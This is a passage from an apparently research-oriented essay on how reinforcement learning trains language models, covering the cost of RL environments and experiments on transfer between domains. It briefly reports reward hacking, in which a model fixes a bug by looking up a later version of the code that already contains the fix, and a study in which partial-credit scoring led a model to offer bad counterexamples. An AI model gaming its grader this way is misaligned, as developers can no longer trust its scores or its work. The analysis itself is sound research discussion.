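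Ord describes these figures as ceilings, since a model may not learn everything that the data offers. He also notes that a grader could give partial credit, and that some bits are worth much more than others, since it always matters whether an attempt succeeded but hardly ever matters exactly how a hasty internet comment was worded. He explains RL's evident success by saying that it produces deep skill in a narrow range of tasks. Pretraining, by contrast, taught models about thousands of subjects their developers never had in mind, so a model that improved on one test usually improved at untested things too. Ord expected this to become less true as labs relied more on RL.

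The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that RL works, despite giving the model few bits of information, because those bits are all about the task being trained. Most of the information in pretraining concerns the choice of words, and much of it is noise for a model that needs to get better at one task. The essay's main evidence is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though it gives the model a signal on every token.

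Morris and colleagues kept a model's seven billion weights fixed and trained only 13 additional numbers that modify its behaviour. Training them with RL raised the model's score on grade-school word problems from 76% to 91%, while training them on worked solutions raised it to only 83%. Thirteen numbers fit in 26 bytes, the space needed for 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to store a method for solving word problems, so most of the ability must already have been in the model, and RL made the model use it reliably. Morris and colleagues add that models of this family may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

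The reply explains how RL can be so effective with so little information, but it supports Ord on breadth. It accepts that RL can move a model only a short way from where pretraining left it and could never teach it a language from scratch. It also attributes models' jagged skill profiles to RL, because all the information RL provides concerns tasks that developers chose. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some evidence of breadth, unless its developers trained it on similar games.

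### Tasks that a model can repeat

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, thinks the best predictor of where AI will do well is how far a model can "practice" a task. In a post that Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) reproduces, he says practice requires an environment that is resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score each one.

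Practice is much more efficient on some computer-scored tasks than on others. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that a model can attempt a coding task 64 times at trivial cost, while a single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 each, 64 experiments would cost $32,000.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks people have paid too much attention to scoring. In June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argued that a task also needs to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. This largely overlaps with Karpathy's first two conditions, but Patel uses it to explain why models had been learning to operate ordinary websites and programs much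 more slowly than they had been learning to code, even though it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a shop or submitted a tax return.

Patel gives several reasons, including that pretraining contains much less good visual data than text, but he emphasises repetition most. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software and let them all try to add a missing feature, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel expected progress to speed up once AI could build faithful copies of websites and applications for itself.

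Computer use has since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model of that name in September 2026, reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The announcement also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. Computer use therefore still seems to lag behind mathematics, although percentages on different tests are not strictly comparable.

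It is hard to say whether copied websites caused the improvement. Kourabi and Dylan Patel reported in January that OpenAI had already bought hundreds of them, but progress still looked slow to Dwarkesh Patel in June. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra came from work on pretraining as well as RL. Dwarkesh Patel's explanation predicts the improvement, but better pretraining on images could also have produced it.

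### Who builds RL environments, and at what cost

Building practice tasks has become an industry, and Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in it for the research institute Epoch AI. A developer has to supply the task, its grader, the actions available to the model and everything those actions affect, such as files or a simulated application. For example, a developer might copy the holiday-rental site Airbnb, ask the model to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and have the grader check the answer. One copied site can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one.

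Coding tasks are easier to mass-produce because programmers have already recorded both the problem and its solution. Kourabi and Dylan Patel describe the SWE-rebench pipeline, which starts with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A program keeps those that fixed a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and the program runs the tests to confirm that at least one fails before the fix and all pass afterwards. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. Another pipeline inserts bugs into working software. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train one of its models.

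Kourabi and Dylan Patel counted more than 35 specialist start-ups that sell environments to the labs. Older companies that used to sell human-labelled data now sell environments too. The labs also build their own, and some software companies help to build environments around their products. Doctors, lawyers and accountants often write the tasks and the marking schemes.

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, but a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. These prices date from early 2026, and better coding agents may have lowered them since. Mechanize estimates that the computing needed to train on a task costs about $2,400, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it saves.

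In 2025 Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, that would buy 500,000 to five million tasks. If each took a person eight hours, the total would be about 460 to 4,600 years of continuous work, well short of the 10,000 years that Barnett and colleagues think RL needs. Training on the tasks would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion in computing.

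It is harder to get good tasks than to get many of them. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Difficulty also matters, as GRPO illustrates. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed on a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

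### Four tasks compared

| Task | Can the model start again from the same point? | What does one attempt take? | What gives the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Yes, with a fresh copy of the code | Minutes or hours of computing | Tests that the code must pass |
| Booking travel | Yes, on a copied website | Minutes on a copy, real money on a live site | A program that checks the booking against the request |
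| Winning a court case | No | Months or years | A judge or jury, once |
| Running a company | No | Years and a lot of money | Profit, which arrives late and depends on much else |

Fixing a bug meets all the conditions, but many different fixes can pass the tests, and some will make the software harder to maintain. A model that practises only against tests gets no feedback on how maintainable its fixes are.

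Booking travel used to be hard for a model to practise but is now fairly easy, at least for the routine part. A developer can fill a copied site with realistic listings and prices and run thousands of attempts on it. The copy will not include a cancelled flight or a hotel that loses a reservation unless somebody adds one. Because companies now sell copied booking sites, Narayanan's travel-booking test of transfer is also weaker, since outsiders who see a model book travel well can't conclude that the skill came from practice on other tasks.

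Nobody can rerun a trial with a different opening argument to see whether the verdict changes, and a lawyer can argue well and still lose because the facts were bad. The verdict is therefore a poor guide to which parts of the work to repeat. Much of a lawyer's preparation is easier to practise. Harvey LAB-AA, a test described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), gives a model a detailed brief and several documents, and any work with an invented citation scores zero. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. Harvey LAB-AA is a test, but a developer could use the same format for practice. A developer could also simulate whole trials, though the model would then learn to persuade the simulated judge, and a real judge might respond differently.

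Running a company is the extreme case of a task that is hard to practise. Patel describes the labs' hope that enough RL would produce an AI that could have built SpaceX if someone had given it $100 million in 2002. To teach this directly with GRPO, a developer would need a group of attempts. Eight attempts would cost $800 million and take years, and each would change the market the others were competing in. If each attempt were scored only as a success or a failure, the eight results would provide at most eight bits of information. Monthly revenue would give more frequent scores, but a model could raise it in ways that ruin the company later.

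Developers can instead train a model on the pieces of a long job. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* suggests that OpenAI did this for Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI says that it trained the system on tasks that required browsing and programming. The article suggests that this made the model more reliable at individual steps, and that the long reports came from prompting it and letting it run for longer. The work of running a company could be divided in the same way. Bookkeeping, coding and answering customers are suited to practice, but deciding which product to make or when to abandon it is not. Patel considers it an open question whether a model that has practised enough of the other pieces would be good at those decisions too.

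## Does practice in one domain improve performance in others?

Patel's question about running a company concerns far transfer, and nobody has done the experiment that would answer it. Researchers have done many smaller experiments, training copies of an open model on one domain and testing them on others.

The size of a gain means little by itself. Suppose that practising mathematics adds nine points to a model's score on a logic test. That is a lot of transfer if practising logic would have added ten points, and very little if it would have added 75. It therefore helps to divide one gain by the other:

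*transfer ratio* = (gain on the target from practice elsewhere) ÷ (gain on the target from equal practice on the target itself)

A ratio of 1 means practice elsewhere worked as well as direct practice, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative ratio means it made performance worse. The ratio is also a rough estimate of *r*, the relative value of practice elsewhere, on which the strong and weak versions of Reed's premise differ.

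In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights, on 5,000 practice problems each, using a different domain for each copy. One copy practised mathematics, another multiple-choice science questions, and a third logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The fourth practised a mixture of 36 other kinds of puzzle. All four learned by GRPO, with eight attempts at each problem.

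On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the copy that practised logic gained 24.2 points and the copy that practised mathematics gained 25.7, so the transfer ratio from logic to mathematics is 24.2/25.7 = 0.94. On new knights-and-knaves puzzles, the mathematics copy gained 9.0 points and the logic copy gained 76.6, so the transfer ratio from mathematics to logic is 9.0/76.6 = 0.12.

These ratios are less precise than they look. At the first training step, when the copies had hardly begun to differ, their scores on MATH500 already ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%. The logic copy happened to have the lowest starting score, which inflates its gain. Measuring every gain from the average starting score lowers the ratio from logic to mathematics to 0.79.

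### Which domains gain from practice elsewhere

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation tasks, the model had to predict the output of a piece of code without running it, and in the table tasks it had to answer questions about tabulated data. For each domain, Cheng and colleagues used RL to train a separate copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 3,000 problems. They did this with both the 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions, trained each copy until its scores stopped rising, and tested every copy on 13 tasks.

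Practice in other domains clearly improved performance in mathematics, code and science. It helped much less with logic, simulation and tables, where most of the improvement came from direct practice. The pattern was very similar for both sizes of model. The simulation result is surprising if transfer depends on how similar the tasks are, because predicting what code does seems close to writing it.

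In the worst cases there was very little transfer, as a comparison with other teams' models suggests. Two teams had trained the same 7-billion-weight base model mainly on mathematics. Their models scored 1.0 and 0.6 out of 100 on zebra puzzles, in which a solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. A model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains, including zebra puzzles, scored 39.4. At 32 billion weights, the mathematics models still scored only 0.5 and 1.2, while the model trained on all six domains scored 45.2.

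The effect of practice in other domains depended on the test's difficulty as well as its subject. Such practice raised scores on the easier mathematics and coding tests, but helped much less on harder ones, such as problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. It added almost nothing on the hardest tests.

Harder mathematics practice didn't improve programming either. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mainly difficult ones, the 7-billion-weight model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

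Yang and colleagues' four domains produced a similar split. The table gives the transfer ratios calculated from their training logs.

| Practised domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Science | 0.81 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Logic | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Puzzles | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

The model gained between 18 and 26 points in mathematics whichever domain it practised, but it needed direct practice to improve in logic and puzzles. Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other, so a single number for the distance between two domains could not predict it.

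Some of this asymmetry probably comes from how the experiment defined its domains. The mathematics copy practised on one collection of problems and was tested on another. The logic copy practised knights-and-knaves puzzles and was tested on more of them, scoring 97.7%. Because it practised almost exactly the tested task, its gain from direct practice was very large. That gain is the denominator for the logic column, so the ratios there are small. If the logic test had covered many kinds of logic problem, the gain from direct practice would probably have been smaller, and these ratios would be higher.

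Both teams suggest that pretraining explains the pattern. Their base models were probably trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice of almost any kind could bring out those abilities, whereas knights-and-knaves puzzles are rarer in pretraining text. This is a plausible guess, but neither team measured how much pretraining text came from each domain.

### The order of practice

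A developer training a model in several domains has to decide whether to teach them together or one after another. Yang and colleagues found that the order can matter more than the choice of domains. The scores below come from separate final tests, which gave different results from the training logs, so they can't be combined with the ratios above.

A model that practised only science scored 38.3% in science. When it went on to practise mathematics, its science score fell to 25.4%, and its mathematics score was 77.8%, five points lower than that of a model that had practised only mathematics. A model that practised mathematics first and then science scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, slightly higher in each than a model that had practised only that subject.

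The gap between training orders widened with three domains. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average score of 70.0%, while the reverse order gave 56.3%. With the reverse order, the model's logic score fell from 87.3% to 63.8%, even though it practised logic last.

Practising all three domains in one run gave the best average score, 71.9%, and a logic score of 95.4%, compared with 88.1% for a copy of the model that practised only logic. Practice in other domains could therefore help logic once the model is also practising logic directly. The transfer ratio would not show this effect because it compares copies that practise only one domain. But the logic-only copy had reached 97.7% in the training log, so the apparent benefit may just reflect how the researchers ran the final test.

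Cheng and colleagues also found that training on a mix of their six domains worked about as well as training on each separately, or better, but mixing did not reliably help with tasks outside those domains. They evaluated their final models on two general tests that none of the six domains covered. At 7 billion weights, the model with practice in all six domains scored lower on both tests than a rival whose practice was mainly in science and mathematics. At 32 billion, the six-domain model matched its best rival on the instruction-following test and scored 5.5 points higher on the other.

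### Practice on games

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) tested transfer from a domain that looks very different from the target. They rewrote several hundred simple video games as text, drawing each scene as a grid of symbols, so that a language model could read the grid and name a move. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these game tasks and, for comparison, a second on 100 difficult mathematics problems and a third on 100 coding problems, all with the same RL recipe. All three then answered 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, which includes algebra, geometry and graph problems as well as some games.

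| Practice | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym | Gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | |
| Code | 59.0% | 2.9 points |
| Mathematics | 62.3% | 6.3 points |
| Games | 63.5% | 7.4 points |

Game practice beat mathematics practice by just 1.2 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 2.0. That range accounts only for the choice of test problems. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one copy of the model per domain, so another run might have reversed the order.

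The ranking also depended on how long the model's answers could be. Mathematics practice led at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, game practice led at 32,000, and there was no clear leader at 16,000. No copy practised on Reasoning Gym itself, so nobody can calculate a transfer ratio for this experiment.

The benefit did not clearly extend to mathematics contests or professional work. On a set of recent mathematics contests, the copy that practised games scored 78.4%, compared with 78.6% for the base model. On two tests of repairing real software, it did slightly worse on one and slightly better on the other, and chance could explain both differences. The game copy had improved at puzzles that resemble games in some ways, such as planning a route through a graph, but there is little sign that it had improved at tasks less similar to games.

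Practice on social tasks also shows, more directly, that practice helps more on similar tasks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a 4-billion-weight model that practised one of six negotiation or social games and was then tested on all six. Of the two games that involved haggling over a price, practising the first raised the score on the second from 0.17 to 0.49, and practising the second raised the score on the first from 0.32 to 0.50. Practising how to schedule meetings made the model considerably worse at one of the haggling games and at job interviews.

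One larger experiment found broader gains. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a 35-billion-weight model that learned to predict how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions. After RL on command-line terminals alone, its score rose by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.5 on software projects, 11.8 on web search and 5.0 on calls to external tools. The text from these systems looks quite different, but the task was the same each time, so this is transfer across subject matter within a single skill.

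### Practice on applications

Companies often train a model for a particular product and need to know whether this damages its other abilities. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained Ling-3.0-Flash to write interactive web applications. The model has 124 billion weights, many more than the other models in these experiments, but it uses only about 5 billion of them for any one token. The grader checked each application against a list of requirements and gave partial credit.

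The share of test applications that passed rose from 26.9% to 41.3%. The researchers then compared the model's scores on five other tests before and after RL:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code in several languages | 25.8 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions over several turns | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Reasoning over long documents | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Reliability of factual knowledge | 18.7 | 20.5 |
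| Contest mathematics | 82.1 | 82.4 |

Performance in the other domains did not get worse, but the gains are too small, and the uncertainty too poorly known, to say that practising web development made the model better at anything else. The comparison also starts after the model had learned from demonstrations, so it would not show any damage done at that earlier stage. Even within web development the improvement was uneven, and the pass rate for one category of application, small software tools, fell from 31.6% to 24.1%.

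*ROSS* (2026) reports a similar result for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that trained further on its own attempts at problems. When it trained on mathematics attempts, all its measured scores for coding and following instructions rose. When it trained on coding attempts, its scores on three mathematics contests stayed roughly the same, changing by −1.8, +1.6 and +2.7 points.

Preserving an ability is a much weaker result than transfer, and corresponds to a ratio near zero but not negative. It still matters for the view that a model's skill is a collection of separate skills. These results suggest that a careful developer can build a broadly capable model one domain at a time, which would be impossible if new practice usually wiped out old skills.

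### Demonstrations and scored attempts

Most of these experiments used RL. Training a model to copy worked solutions seems to carry over to other domains less well.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 published models that had become good at mathematics. Those trained by RL had usually kept or improved their other abilities, whereas many of those trained on demonstrations had lost some. Because the models also differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled test, training copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same set of mathematics problems. Some copies learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model, either with or without a long stretch of reasoning. Another copy saw only the problems, made its own attempts, and received a score for the final answer.

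The table gives average scores over three groups of four tests. The second group includes science, coding, planning and medical questions. The third includes tests of holding a conversation and following instructions.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Demonstrations with short reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Demonstrations with long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
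| Scored attempts | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

These averages come from the individual test scores, and three differ from those printed in the paper. Both methods taught the model mathematics, but training on demonstrations badly damaged its performance on simpler tasks, while RL slightly improved it.

The middle column makes both methods look better than they are, because much of the gain comes from a single planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7 and every trained copy scored at least 65. On the other three tests, RL added an average of 9.5 points and demonstrations with long reasoning added 0.9. The losses in the last column may also be partly superficial. After training on those demonstrations, the score on a test of spotting invented facts fell from 35.7 to 2.3. A fall that large probably means the model had stopped answering in the expected form, not that it had forgotten what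 was true.

Huan and colleagues summarise their results in a "Transferability Index", which divides the relative gain on other tests by the relative gain in mathematics. Unlike the transfer ratio, the index doesn't account for how much direct practice on the other tests would have achieved.

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, compared RL with training on demonstrations, using test items that each isolate one of five skills: calculating, listing every possible case, simulating a process step by step, recalling a fact, and spotting an error in an argument. Models trained by RL on mathematics improved fairly evenly across the five. Models trained on demonstrations improved unevenly. One with 4 billion weights became about three times as good as its base model at spotting errors, but worse at listing cases and simulating processes. Neither method helped much outside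 mathematics and science. This is only partly independent confirmation, since Bai and colleagues used Huan and colleagues' 14-billion-weight models, and Huan is an author of both papers.

A later experiment shows one way copying goes wrong. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, made mathematical theorems false by removing one condition from each, then trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 demonstrations of how to disprove such statements. Every statement in the training data was false, and the model learned to call true statements false too. When asked directly whether a series of true theorems were true, it called 70% of them false, compared with 2.6% for the base model, though the base model often ran out of space before giving a verdict.

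Zouak and colleagues then gave the same model RL, still using only false statements, with a program checking each counterexample. In the training format, the model's recognition of true theorems had fallen from 27% to 0% after the demonstrations. RL raised it to 66% when the score depended only on success. When the researchers added partial credit for counterexamples that met some of the conditions, the model disproved false statements just as well but recognised only 33% of true theorems, because a bad counterexample now scored higher than admitting that there was none. So RL is not automatically safer than copying, since a badly designed score can teach a similar habit.

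It may also matter whose solutions the model imitates. In the *ROSS* experiments, one copy of the model learned by imitating its own successful attempts at mathematics problems. It improved on two coding tests and one instruction-following test, and by more than a copy trained with the paper's more selective method. Training on text the model could have written itself presumably changes it less than training on another model's writing.

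### Does practice elsewhere teach anything new?

Nearly all the positive results can be explained without assuming that skill transfers between domains. Practice in another domain might only teach a model to finish its answers and present them correctly, or draw out abilities it already had from pretraining. Base models may ramble, leave out the final answer or put it where the grading program cannot find it. Practice on any graded task would fix these problems and raise scores in every domain.

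Yang and colleagues' science results strongly support this explanation. The science test, GPQA, consists of graduate-level questions with four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. At the start of training, the copies scored between 8% and 11%. A model can't score that far below chance through ignorance alone, so the copies must often have failed to give a usable answer. After practice, the mathematics copy scored 19.6% and the logic copy 21.5%, both still below chance. Only the puzzle copy, at 29.2%, and the science copy, at 36.9%, beat chance, by about 4 and 12 points. The ratios of 0.33 and 0.49 in the science column may therefore reflect no transfer of scientific skill.

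Zouak and colleagues separated the effect of learning the answer format from other gains by comparing two mathematics tests. On MATH500, their base model scored only 13%, mostly because it didn't follow the required format. Demonstrations of counterexamples raised this to 55%. On a grade-school test, where the base model already used the right format, it scored 83% before the demonstrations and 82% after them. RL then raised the score to 88%. Most of the large gain therefore came from learning the format, but RL also produced a smaller gain that format doesn't explain.

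Finishing more answers within the length limit could explain much of the GlyphBench result. The base model hit the limit in 22.6% of its answers to the Reasoning Gym problems. After game practice, it did so in only 6.5%, and its average answer was about a third shorter. The share of unfinished answers fell by 16 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that mathematics and code practice also reduced unfinished answers, so this can't fully explain why game practice helped more than the other two. It could still explain most of why all three did better than the base model.

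Another version of the deflationary explanation is that practice elsewhere makes models more persistent, so they work through more steps before answering. Cheng and colleagues' results only partly fit this. During RL, answers became longer in science and mathematics but shorter in code, logic and tables, so persistence can't be what models learned from practice in the last three domains.

Researchers can test whether training gave a model a new ability or made it more reliable at an old one by letting the base model try each problem many times and counting how many problems it solves at least once. If it solves as many as the trained model, training mostly made an existing ability more reliable. On AIME problems, Cheng and colleagues' 7-billion-weight base model caught up with its trained version at 64 tries. On zebra puzzles, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models. RL seems to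 have made the models more reliable at mathematics they had already learned in pretraining, but taught them something new about the puzzles. The difference between the two domains was less clear at 32 billion weights, where the trained model stayed ahead in mathematics too.

This supports Reed's side more than it may seem to. If practice elsewhere mainly brings out skills that a model picked up in pretraining from records of the target domain, transfer depends on those records and can't replace them. Results in a domain with few records, such as negotiating a treaty, would then resemble those in the table's logic column, not the mathematics column.

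The best evidence against this is an experiment in which training on puzzles improved a model's mathematics even when it had many tries at each problem. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-weight model further training on only constraint puzzles, then measured the share of difficult olympiad problems it could solve at least once in 32 tries. Learning from puzzle demonstrations raised that share by 7 percentage points, and RL on puzzles raised it by another 6. The demonstrations had taught the model certain kinds of reasoning step, which RL then combined into longer chains of calculating and checking. RL also made the model less likely to propose a hypothesis or abandon a failing approach, so the researchers added a reward for unusual correct solutions to counteract this.

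This is hard to explain by format or reliability alone, though 32 tries is fewer than the 64 that Cheng and colleagues' base model needed to catch up. The model must have learned its mathematical facts in pretraining, but the puzzles may have taught it a way of using them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, reached a similar conclusion about tools. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, letting them write and run code as they worked. On a test covering subjects such as physics, biology and business, their 7-billion-weight model scored 73.6%, while Alibaba's ordinary chat version scored 60.4% without code and 52.3% with it. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model had learned when and how to use code, not facts about other subjects. This skill transferred, but it helps only where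 code is useful and the model already knows enough to decide what to calculate.

### Small models, short runs and familiar tests

Most of these models have between 4 and 35 billion weights, and the strongest commercial systems are probably much larger. Size might matter a great deal, but the evidence within this range is mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the pattern of transfer between domains hardly changed between 7 and 32 billion weights, but RL in mathematics gave the larger model a gain that its base model could not match even with many attempts.

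The choice of base model may matter more than its size, and nearly all of these experiments used Qwen. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model practised on the same mathematics data, and their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions.

The runs were also very short. If each of Yang and colleagues' 5,000 problems would take a person five minutes, a copy received about 17 days of practice, compared with the 10,000 years that Barnett and colleagues think RL needs. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether Barnett and colleagues are right to predict broad generalisation. They do show that there were few signs of it early in practice, at least outside the domains that pretraining had already covered.

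The choice of tests probably makes transfer look stronger than it is. Almost every experiment trained and tested models on short written problems with a single checkable answer, because RL and automatic grading both need such problems. A model that has learned to reason step by step, stop in time and state a clear answer will do better on all of them. None of these experiments tested whether training on mathematics improves longer, open-ended work, such as drafting a contract or managing a project over several weeks, where much of what the model learned about answering test questions would not help.

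## Why does practice spread to some tasks and damage others?

Better formatting and greater reliability can explain many of the gains outside a practised domain, but they don't explain losses, or why the same practice can help one model and harm another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Each model made about 1.6 million attempts. The table gives some of their scores before and after training.

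| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Calling software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Questions about a passage | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

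On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse, though a few of these changes were less than one point. Both models got worse at following instructions, at spotting invented facts and at refusing harmful requests on two tests.

Some of the opposite changes in the two models' scores may reflect how much training each model had already received. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas Qwen had only been pretrained. Qwen's jump on questions about a passage probably came largely from learning to answer in the expected form. Gemma also gained only 2 points on MATH500, against Qwen's 12.

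Some of the damage was superficial too. One task required the model to call a software tool that looks up facts about axolotls. Before the mathematics practice, Qwen made a single correct call. Afterwards it made the same call, then wrote a request for the tool's output, made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. Qwen could still call the tool correctly but no longer stopped after doing so.

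### What a model can solve in many tries

Giving a model many tries at each problem, as in the zebra-puzzle experiment, helps to tell a new ability from a more reliable old one. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in N tries Pass@N. If the chance of success on one try is *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

and Pass@N is the average of this over all the problems in a test. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to Pass@1, but the model has a 47% chance of solving it in 64 tries and will almost certainly solve it in 1,024.

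The researchers collected 1,024 attempts at every problem in six tests, including BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets.

| Test | Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
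| BoxNet | Qwen | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| BoxNet | Gemma | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

Practice most often raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On tasks where the base model rarely succeeded, such as BoxNet, practice instead widened the range of problems the model could solve. After practice, Gemma solved 14 new BoxNet puzzles but produced 2,819 fewer correct attempts on the 16 it could already solve, so its average success rate fell.

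The AIME figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Each contest has only 30 problems, and Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 comes from two of them. In 1,024 attempts, the base model had solved one of these three times and the other once. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in that many attempts. The trained model was also still ahead at 256 attempts, which is more than most users would make.

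The damage is clearer in programming. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems. On a test of 377 contest problems, its Pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 238 to 228. One problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers, which is fast to compute if the list is sorted first. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but the trained copy never did, because all its programs ran out of time. The grader may have contributed by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, since a slow program can pass the tests with short lists.

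### Fewer strategies, and some that look new

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared how the base model and the mathematics-trained Qwen approached 240 questions, with 16 attempts each. A language model summarised the strategy behind each attempt and grouped attempts that used the same strategy. Trying every case and simplifying the algebra, for example, counted as different strategies.

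The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one coding question, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used one of them in all 16 attempts. But 12.7% of the trained model's attempts (487 of 3,840) used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On another coding question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of 16 attempts.

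The model may already have used these strategies before practice. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. A second batch of base attempts would also contain some strategies missing from the first, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the 12.7% came from practice. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that researchers usually can't tell whether a behaviour was absent before RL or only improbable.

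### Practice as a change in the choice of strategy

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* offers a mathematical model in which RL adds no new strategies. In this model, the LLM solves a problem by choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Practice makes it more likely to choose strategies that solve the practised problems, and this change in preference spreads to other tasks that the LLM represents in a similar way. Such a task benefits if it needs the strategies that practice favoured, but suffers if it needs one that practice made rare.

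Let P₀(*s* | *x*) be the probability that the base model chooses strategy *s* on task *x*, and P(*s* | *x*) the probability after practice. The chance of solving *x* is the sum, over all strategies that are valid for *x*, of

P(*s* | *x*) × *e*(*x*, *s*),

where *e*(*x*, *s*) is the chance of carrying out the strategy correctly. Suppose the model practises one problem *x*, which multiplies the probability of strategy *s* by *m*(*s*) = P(*s* | *x*) / P₀(*s* | *x*). For a new task *y*,

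P(*s* | *y*) ∝ P₀(*s* | *y*) × *m*(*s*)ᶜ.

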